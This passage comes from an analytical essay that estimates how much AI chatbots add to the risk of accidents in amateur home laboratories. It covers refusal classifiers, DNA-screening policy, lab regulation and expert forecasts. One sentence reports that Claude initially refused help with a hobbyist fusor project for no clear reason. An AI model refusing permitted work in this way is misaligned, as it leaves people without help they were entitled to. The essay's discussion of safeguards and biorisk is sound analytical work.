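Only the shared laboratory does much to protect the person who grows microbes from drain swabs. He doesn't know what he is growing and may well be the most likely of the three to catch an infection.

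### Refusals and classifiers

AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. Several also run classifiers, separate filters that label a conversation harmful or harmless. In biology, both measures mainly target help with weapons. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early set of classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick its model from 86% to 4.4%, while the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. These figures cover only deliberate attempts to get forbidden help and refusals of ordinary conversations. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for catching well-meaning amateurs who are about to make a mistake.

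Filters let through questions about low-hazard home projects because they look like ordinary biology. A question about growing bacteria from a drain could come from a schoolchild, a plumber or a nurse, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of biology teaching. Blocking the question would also keep the hobbyist from seeing any warning that came with the answer.

Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, and announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that they then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish work on nuclear weapons from talk about energy,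 medicine or policy. In tests on invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those three figures reveal what the test set looked like. If a share p of the prompts concerned weapons, then

0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962

and p is about 0.73. FedScoop reports that the set had more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 of every 300 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the usual 95% level.

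Even a low false-alarm rate would matter, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. If 10 of every 10,000 nuclear conversations concerned weapons, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with nine or ten of the weapons conversations. Anthropic's classifier raised some false alarms in real use, when people asked about nuclear weapons in the news from the Middle East. Reviewing several flagged conversations together then showed that these were harmless. At the time, Anthropic called the classifier experimental and ran it on only part of Claude's traffic.

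The error rates hardly matter for accidents, though. A teenager who takes smoke detectors apart is not developing a weapon, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would label his questions harmless. It would also label questions about the San Francisco fusor harmless. Claude initially refused to help with the fusor a year before Anthropic announced the classifier, so the refusal must have had some other cause.

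Developers could use the same method to detect when someone is working with a hazard at home, and add a warning to the answer instead of blocking it. A false alarm would then waste only a few seconds of the user's time. No developer seems to have announced such a system.

Developers' classifiers protect only the services that run them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a classifier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that China's AI industry relies more on open models and is therefore harder to govern through safeguards in the models. This gap seriously weakens the defence against attackers but matters less for accidents, because classifiers already let most hobbyists' questions through.

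### DNA, pathogens and radioactive sources

Controls on materials work whatever an AI system says, because advice doesn't put a sample in anyone's hands. To see this, split h, the chance of reaching a hazardous stage, into the chance g of getting the material and the chance s of being able to use it:

h = g × s

If AI doubled s but a new rule cut g by three-quarters, h would still fall by half. But g is close to 1 for bacteria that already live in a drain, and no rule on suppliers can lower it.

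Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders before shipping them. ChinaTalk says they usually compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who is buying, and then fill, delay or reject the order. The sequence check doesn't depend on the buyer's motives, so if a hobbyist copies a toxin gene from a paper without realising what it does, the company should contact them before shipping anything. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the risk as "unintentional or deliberate misuse".

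American policy on screening has changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to funding requirements under President Biden. In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. It required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The National Institutes of Health said it would keep to the 2024 version, but other agencies stopped implementing it.

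The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report flagged orders, and check sequences with software that NIST has tested. New benchtop synthesis machines must not run any job that the software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

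The US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so people working in home laboratories don't have to follow it. An amateur benefits only if his supplier chooses to screen every customer. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will push companies to do so. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to carry out its role.

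Partial coverage is worth more against carelessness than against malice. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, and hobbyists chose their suppliers at random, the share of unwittingly dangerous orders that somebody caught would be

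0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

An attacker would not choose at random. A hobbyist who thinks his order is harmless has no reason to do otherwise, apart from price.

Screening could also discourage hobbyists from asking for help. Under the new policy, flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. That makes sense for a possible attack, but an amateur who has made a mistake needs an explanation more than a visit from federal agents. If stories of such visits spread, other hobbyists may become more secretive.

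Congress could extend screening to all gene synthesis orders, regardless of who pays. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Both were still pending in mid-November, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could also lead foreign companies to adopt screening so they can keep selling to the United States, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

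Rules on dangerous pathogens already apply to private individuals, through the federal register in the United States and a similar list in Britain. Culture collections, which sell reference strains to laboratories, generally won't supply private homes. These controls are probably a major reason amateurs rarely handle the most dangerous organisms, although lack of interest must be another.

Screening orders and chatbot questions doesn't help when nobody knows that a pathogen is there. In 2017 German authorities found disease-causing bacteria, some of them resistant to antibiotics, in a mail-order gene-editing kit that was supposed to contain a harmless strain. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control judged the risk to users to be low. A buyer could have grown these bacteria at home while following every instruction, ordering nothing suspicious and asking a chatbot only sensible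 questions. Quality checks on kits would prevent such accidents, though they have little to do with AI or terrorism.

Regulators license strong radioactive sources and generally exempt weak ones in consumer goods, so a hobbyist can buy a smoke detector but could not get a licence for a radiotherapy source. In the earlier risk formula, licensing mainly limits S, the harm per accident. A hobbyist could still contaminate a shed, and radioactive-source licences don't cover the power supply of a fusor.

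Licensing also works only if the regulator follows up. Brazil's regulator had licensed the source that killed four people in Goiânia, but the clinic's operators moved out and left it behind without telling the regulator. Nobody involved intended any harm, so a rule that makes owners pay in advance for a source's disposal would do more to prevent a similar accident than any check on buyers' motives.

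### Home laboratories and the law

Britain's rules on genetic modification apply to amateurs as well as companies. Anyone who wants to modify microorganisms must assess the risk and notify the Health and Safety Executive before first using a building for this work. Riskier work needs further notice or consent. These rules grew out of EU law, which still imposes similar duties in member states. Germany is stricter, and modifying even harmless bacteria outside a registered facility is an offence there.

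In the United States, no general federal rule requires private individuals to report modifying a harmless bacterium at home, but some places have their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required permits for recombinant DNA work since the 1970s, regardless of who funds it. Federal policy has become stricter for professionals. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes rules from July 2026 that require funded institutions to review all their life-science research and train researchers every year. Home laboratories have no federal grants, so the threat of losing funding doesn't affect them.

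The European approach covers more people, but it targets genetic modification, which is often not the source of the danger. A British hobbyist has to notify the regulator about making harmless bacteria glow, but generally not about growing unmodified bacteria from a drain, which is more likely to make them ill.

Reedley drew attention to a gap in American law: no agency had the routine job of inspecting a private laboratory like Zhu's. KVPR's *Few cities join Fresno County ordinance to regulate biolabs* (2026) says that neither the state nor the federal government regulates private laboratories. This slightly overstates the gap, because the federal pathogen list and hazardous-waste laws apply to everyone.

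Fresno County, which includes Reedley, responded in January 2024 with an ordinance that requires yearly inspections of private laboratories and gives health officials more power to enter them. By February 2026, only five of the county's 15 cities had joined. The clean-up at Reedley took 14 agencies 76 days, so catching one such site early could justify the effort of yearly inspections. But inspectors can visit only the laboratories they know about, and someone who works in a spare room may not think of it as a laboratory.

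Two members of Congress from the region proposed the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025* (H.R. 5747), which would make distributors of highly pathogenic agents keep logbooks (U.S. Congress, 2025). After the discovery in Las Vegas, six House members asked for a hearing and a committee vote (Office of Congressman Jim Costa, *Central Valley Congressman Costa Calls on Congress to Advance Bipartisan Illegal Biolab*, 2026). A Senate version, the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026*, followed on 26 March 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026).

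Neither bill had made visible progress by June. LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB5747* (2025) shows no action on the House bill after its referral to committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the Senate version as still with the health committee. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

Logbooks would help somewhat with accidents. If someone fell ill, or died and left a full freezer, officials could find out what that person had bought, which would help doctors choose a treatment and help the clean-up crew identify the material. But the logs would not cover organisms that people collected themselves or material that changed hands privately.

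### Help for amateurs

Community laboratories deal with carelessness more directly than any of these rules do, because other members can see mistakes such as an open drink on the bench. Genspace, BUGSS in Baltimore and SoundBio Lab in Seattle offer biosafety level 1 space. Such laboratories typically limit members to low-risk organisms and teach safety before anyone starts.

Amateurs who work elsewhere can sometimes get expert advice. In 2013 DIYbio.org launched a free online service where professional biosafety officers answered questions. An LLM answers faster, but an amateur might feel more accountable to a safety officer.

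The iGEM competition has a more formal programme. Teams must tell the organisers which organisms and parts they plan to use, and get advance approval for any that aren't on a list of low-risk ones. The organisers can disqualify a team that breaks the rules. This probably works well on students who want a medal and have an instructor to answer to, but the organisers have no such leverage over a hobbyist who isn't competing.

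None of these programmes seems to have published evidence that it reduces accidents. Community laboratories have no confirmed infections on record, but neither do people who work at home, and nobody has counted the hours either group works. CDC's survey after the 2010–11 *Salmonella* outbreak indirectly suggests that written rules may matter less than what people learn. If the 64 listed community laboratories kept a shared log of spills, near misses and hours worked, they could produce the first accident rate for amateur biology within a year or two.

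Some people in the movement object that stricter rules push amateurs out of supervised spaces and into their kitchens. They can point to the decline of Britain's community laboratories after the notification rules of 2014.

The evidence that the rules caused the decline is thin. Activity kept growing for two or three years after 2014. The 2014 regulations also replaced a set from 2000 that already required notice before anyone first used a building for genetic modification, so the basic duty was older than the community laboratories. Stricter enforcement could still have contributed to the decline, as could amateurs learning about the rules late. If the rules were the main cause, community laboratories should also have declined in EU countries with similar duties, but nobody appears to have made that comparison.

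Even if the rules did close laboratories, accidents would rise only if enough members carried on at home. Let x be the share who do, and ρ (rho) the danger of home work relative to the same work in a shared laboratory. Closure increases accidents among those members when

x × ρ > 1

More than 20% of the former members would have to continue at home if home work is five times as dangerous, and more than half if it is twice as dangerous. Neither number is known for Britain, because nobody seems to have asked the former members what they did next. There can't be many of them, so a short questionnaire would probably be enough to find out.

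## How large is the added risk?

A rough calculation suggests that the risk of basement-scale accidents with AI assistance is about 1.7 times the risk with the internet alone, but other plausible inputs give multiples from 0.5 to nearly 7. The calculation multiplies AI's effects on the four factors in the earlier risk formula. Researchers have measured only the effect on h, the chance that an attempt reaches a hazardous stage, and they relied on proxy measures.

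| Factor | Best evidence on AI's effect | Status | Example | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (people who attempt hazardous work) | Stories such as the dog's cancer vaccine, but no counts of amateurs before and after chatbots | Anecdote | 1.2 | 1 to 2 |
| h (chance of reaching a hazardous stage) | How often novices succeeded at laboratory tasks in one trial | Measured by proxy | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
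| a (chance of an accident there) | Tests of what AI models know about safety, and one case of bromide poisoning, but no accident counts | Unknown | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| S (harm per accident) | No data on what people do after an exposure | Unknown | 1 | Held at 1 |

### A worked example

Multiplying the example values gives

1.2 × 1.42 × 1 × 1 ≈ 1.7

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because every value except the 1.42 is a guess. Even the 1.42, which comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues, is a poor fit because it describes mid-2025 models and novices in a stocked laboratory. It may be too low for today's hobbyists, who have better models. But it also measures finished tasks. The halfway milestone in cell culture is more relevant to accidents, and the ratio there was only 1.17.

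Taking the lowest value in each range, and then the highest, gives

1 × 0.74 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5

2 × 2.62 × 1.3 ≈ 6.8

The data therefore don't even show whether AI raises or lowers the risk. Also varying S, from half to double its old value, would widen the range to 0.26–13.6.

All the factors are unlikely to sit at the same end of their ranges at once. Suppose each range is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale and the factors are independent. The variances of the logarithms then add up, and the standard deviation of the total is

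√(0.32² + 0.18² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.40

The middle value becomes about 1.9, the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 4.1, and the chance that AI raises the risk is about 94%. That 94% depends largely on the assumption that AI never deters anyone. With N fixed at 1, the chance of an increase drops to about 79%. A different guess about a would change it again.

The factors may not be independent either. If AI brought in 20% more people and the newcomers were twice as accident-prone as existing hobbyists, N × a would rise by 40% instead of 20%, and the 1.7 in the example would become 2.0.

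### Small risks and rare disasters

The number of added infections depends on the baseline risk as well as the ratio. Suppose 2,000 amateurs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching an infection from the work in a given year, which would mean about two infections a year. At 1.7 times the risk there would be between three and four, and the full range of ratios gives one to 14. Even 14 would be far fewer than the 109 people who fell ill in the teaching-laboratory outbreak of 2010–11.

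Expected harm can rise much faster than the number of infections. With two kinds of accident, the overall ratio is

R′/R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

where w is each kind's share of the expected harm without AI, and r is how much AI multiplies the harm from that kind. In the earlier outbreak example, one transmissible accident in a thousand accounted for about three-quarters of the expected cases. If AI tripled the risk of that accident and raised the others by a fifth, the ratio would be

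0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 2.55

Expected harm would then rise by 155%, but the number of accidents would rise by only about 20%, so counting accidents would greatly understate the increase in harm.

### Four kinds of accident

AI probably increases minor biological accidents, perhaps by a fifth to a half, though this is a judgment and safety advice could cancel the increase. The effect is likely to be modest partly because growing bacteria is already easy. If nine in ten people who try it at home succeed without AI, AI can multiply the success rate by at most 1.11. Most of the increase would have to come from new hobbyists or from existing ones taking on more projects. The result would be a few more infections a year, mostly stomach upsets within one household.

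For transmissible pathogens, h starts close to zero, so AI could multiply it several times before reaching any such limit. But hardly any amateurs want to work with these organisms, and chatbot refusals, pathogen lists and DNA screening were designed to stop this kind of project. Even with AI, the chance of a serious outbreak from a home laboratory in any one year is probably still very small. Such outbreaks probably also account for most of the expected harm that AI adds, and nobody has the data to say whether AI has changed their likelihood by 10% or by a factor of five.

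AI probably makes radioactive contamination slightly more common, since an LLM can shorten the search for material. The cases of the three best-known amateur collectors, Hahn, Handl and Lidden, became public over almost thirty years. If AI doubled the rate, there would be about one more such case per decade, plus any that nobody hears about. Household material is only weakly radioactive, so the harm is limited to a clean-up bill and perhaps a slightly higher risk of cancer.

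The added risk of amateurs causing a nuclear explosion is effectively zero, because they cannot get the fissile material. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues more generally that only large, state-like actors could build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge.

### Many weak actors, or a few strong ones

In 2020, Sandberg and Nelson published a risk-chain model, mainly with attackers in mind, that estimates who would probably be behind a biological event if one happened. It doesn't estimate how likely such an event is, but it helps to show whether home laboratories deserve attention.

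The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that actors' "power", meaning roughly their resources and ability, follows a power law, so a few actors have a great deal and most have very little. The second is that the chance of succeeding at each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle, and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

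A cruder version with only two groups shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor succeeds at any step 20% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. If all of them try, the number of weak successes for each strong one after n steps is

10,000 × (0.2 / 0.9)ⁿ

With eight steps, there are about 0.06 successes by weak actors for each success by a strong actor, so strong actors account for nearly all successes. With four steps, the ratio is about 24 to 1, and weak actors account for 96% of successes.

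An attacker has to make an organism, keep it alive and find a way to spread it. A hobbyist can have an accident after only the first step, so weak actors are more of a concern under the model for accidents than for attacks. However, this reasoning extends the model, and a hobbyist growing something harmless can complete every step without endangering anyone.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. If a beginner has a 90% chance of getting each of three steps right and a 1% chance of getting a fourth right, his chance of finishing the project is 0.9³ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. If AI made the three easy steps certain, his chance of finishing would rise only to 1%. If AI instead improved only the hard step, raising it to 5%, his chance of finishing would be 3.6%. AI can therefore help a lot with most of a project and make little difference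 to h.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that neither poorly resourced attackers nor anyone acting by accident could produce an organism capable of causing a global catastrophe. He considers only organisms of this kind, which he says must be new to the people trying to fight them and must spread over large areas. Whether a new organism will spread depends mostly on the people, animals and surroundings it meets. Nobody can calculate that from its genes, so the developer would have to test it in something close to the real world. Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks AI would not help much, because the missing data would have to come from the real world.

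If Montague is right, people can stop worrying that a hobbyist will accidentally create a catastrophic new disease, but an accident can also start with a pathogen that already spreads. The people infected in the SARS laboratory accidents caught a virus that had already spread naturally, and the influenza strain that returned in 1977 had circulated decades earlier. Montague replies that doctors would recognize such a pathogen and could respond faster, which is a reason to expect less harm but not to rule it out. His difficulty multipliers also seem to be reasoned guesses, since he offers the model as a substitute for missing data.

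### What forecasters expect

Published estimates exist for the risk of large epidemics, but none is specifically about home laboratories. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

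*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people plan attacks.

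Parry, Williams and colleagues connected the forecasts to the Active Site trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 77 people before the results were known and 65 of them again afterwards. They also asked how the forecasts would change if a future trial found that 25% of LLM users finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of people with only the internet.

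| Estimate | Event | Starting risk per year | With more capable AI | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | Human-caused epidemics |
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | Attacks only |
| Righetti's reviewers | Epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.1% | 0.6% | Attacks only |
| Parry and colleagues | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | Accidents and attacks |

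The figures are medians or central estimates, and the people who gave them were very unsure. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasters' estimates of the existing risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That disagreement is much larger than even the fivefold increase the median expert expected from AI, shown in the first row.

In the 1.5% scenario, AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the median forecast then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, when o3's result was already public, and got a median of 0.3%. Comparing two different groups is rough, but it suggests that experts worry less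 about high test scores once AI has achieved them. Participants in the first survey may also have imagined that a world with such AI would differ in other ways, in which case the extra 1.2 percentage points were not purely an effect of AI.

After seeing how little LLMs had helped novices in the trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

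The answers about a hypothetical future trial are more useful here, because they show how forecasters convert laboratory skill into risk. Five times the success rate gave only 2.3 times the risk (0.7/0.3). If risk rises as a power β of the skill ratio, then

β = ln(0.7/0.3) / ln 5 ≈ 0.53

and a ratio of 1.42 would raise the risk by a factor of 1.42^0.53, or about 1.2. The worked example let h rise in full proportion to skill. The forecasters evidently thought other obstacles would absorb much of the gain, as they would in an attack that also needs planning and a means of release. An accident has fewer such obstacles, so 1.2 may be too low for accidents.

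Forecasters who had seen the results expected 7% of LLM users to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group's success rate stayed at 6.6%, LLM users would be about 1.7 times as likely to succeed in 2030, which by the same rule would raise the risk of a large outbreak by about a third. These forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI in the laboratory, and they may have overcorrected. Other forecasters had badly underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test.

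### How much of this is about accidents?

Righetti's estimate excludes accidents. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include both accidental and intentional releases but don't say how much of the 0.3% comes from each. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the earlier survey gives no breakdown either. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about events before 2030, *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, also combines the two. It covers only engineered organisms, which leaves out the ordinary bacteria that hobbyists are most likely to grow. The roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) considered accidental releases but concentrated on deliberate misuse.

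A 2022 forecasting tournament included a separate question about accidents. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters and biological-risk experts expected fewer than one laboratory escape killing at least 1,000 people by 2050. Averaged over about 28 years, that is a chance of less than 3.6% a year. The forecast covers every laboratory in the world, so it can serve as a ceiling on the starting risk in home laboratories. It provides little evidence about AI's effect because the tournament ended the month before ChatGPT came out.

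To get from a general forecast to home accidents, one has to guess two shares. Suppose half of the 0.3% comes from accidents and 1% of those accidents start in home laboratories. The yearly chance of an epidemic that starts this way is

0.003 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000015

or about 1 in 67,000. Multiplying by 1.7 gives 1 in 39,000, and by 6.8 gives about 1 in 9,800. Any of these is small, though with at least 100,000 deaths in most such epidemics, the highest would mean an average of about ten deaths a year. Someone who thinks the home share is 0.01% would divide that by 100, and no existing data would prove him wrong.

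Righetti's model of attacks can also be partly adapted to accidents. In his scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an attack rises only sevenfold because he assumes that the less-trained newcomers are less likely to attempt one. The number of capable people matters for accidents too, but the motive would be curiosity or ambition, which may be much more common than a wish to kill. If one capable person in a million tried something dangerous out of curiosity each year, there would be one attempt about every 11 years at the lower number and about one a year at the higher. This rate is invented, and the scenario assumes AI models that help far more than those in the trial did.

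Righetti warns that experts can use similar methods and still reach vastly different conclusions. One of his examples is a 2015 disagreement between Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz about laboratory accidents. If specialists could not agree about professional laboratories, which at least keep records, we should not expect a precise figure for home laboratories.

### Negligible, or serious and growing?

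In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the available research and concluded that the LLMs and specialised biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps leading to harm, including access to materials, skills and facilities, instead of testing only what AI systems know. Their review covers biological risk in general and is mostly about misuse, but the argument also applies to accidents in home laboratories, because a person who lacks the organism, the equipment or the practical skill can't cause harm, however good the chatbot is.

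Some later evidence supports the sceptics. The largest trial found no significant advantage for LLM users, and forecasters lowered their estimates when they saw it. Sceptics can add that most amateurs grow harmless organisms, that the internet already offered a great deal of information, and that nobody has confirmed an infection in two decades of amateur biology. On this view, the risk is so close to zero that it remains negligible even after AI multiplies it. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, complain that the field pays too much attention to a lone virus terrorist and too little to states and organised groups. A careless hobbyist would presumably be an even lower priority.

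Other evidence now counts against the 2024 conclusion. *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out that the review relied partly on safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which became more cautious within months. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it in a trial about acquiring biological weapons. The trial tested plans for an attack, so it is weak evidence about accidents such as spilling a culture at home. But it does show that AI added a good deal to what people could find for themselves.

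People who expect the risk to grow also dispute how much the internet alone already helped. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that typing a question and getting a complete answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself." Getting answers this easily could raise N as well as h, because someone who would have given up after an evening of searching may now carry on. Their best recent evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who traced many of the trial's failures to wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give. If bad advice was a large part of the barrier, h will rise as the advice improves, even if beginners remain just as clumsy.

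The two sides differ mainly over how much AI changes h for projects that nearly everyone used to fail at, including work with pathogens that spread. If the hardest step in those projects is physical, such as getting the organism or handling it properly, better advice will barely change h. If the hardest step is choosing the right design and noticing mistakes, h could rise quickly from a very low level. Neither side has much reason to think AI greatly changes how often people manage to grow bacteria from a drain, because that was always easy.

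AI assistance probably raises the risk, as the sceptics' opponents argue, but at the moment the sceptics have the stronger case that the increase is small. The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it does not show the same for newer models. Active Site's repeat of the trial should therefore change opinions more than another set of test scores would. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would be 1.3% a year if half the participants could finish the core tasks, compared with 0.3% if only one in twenty could.
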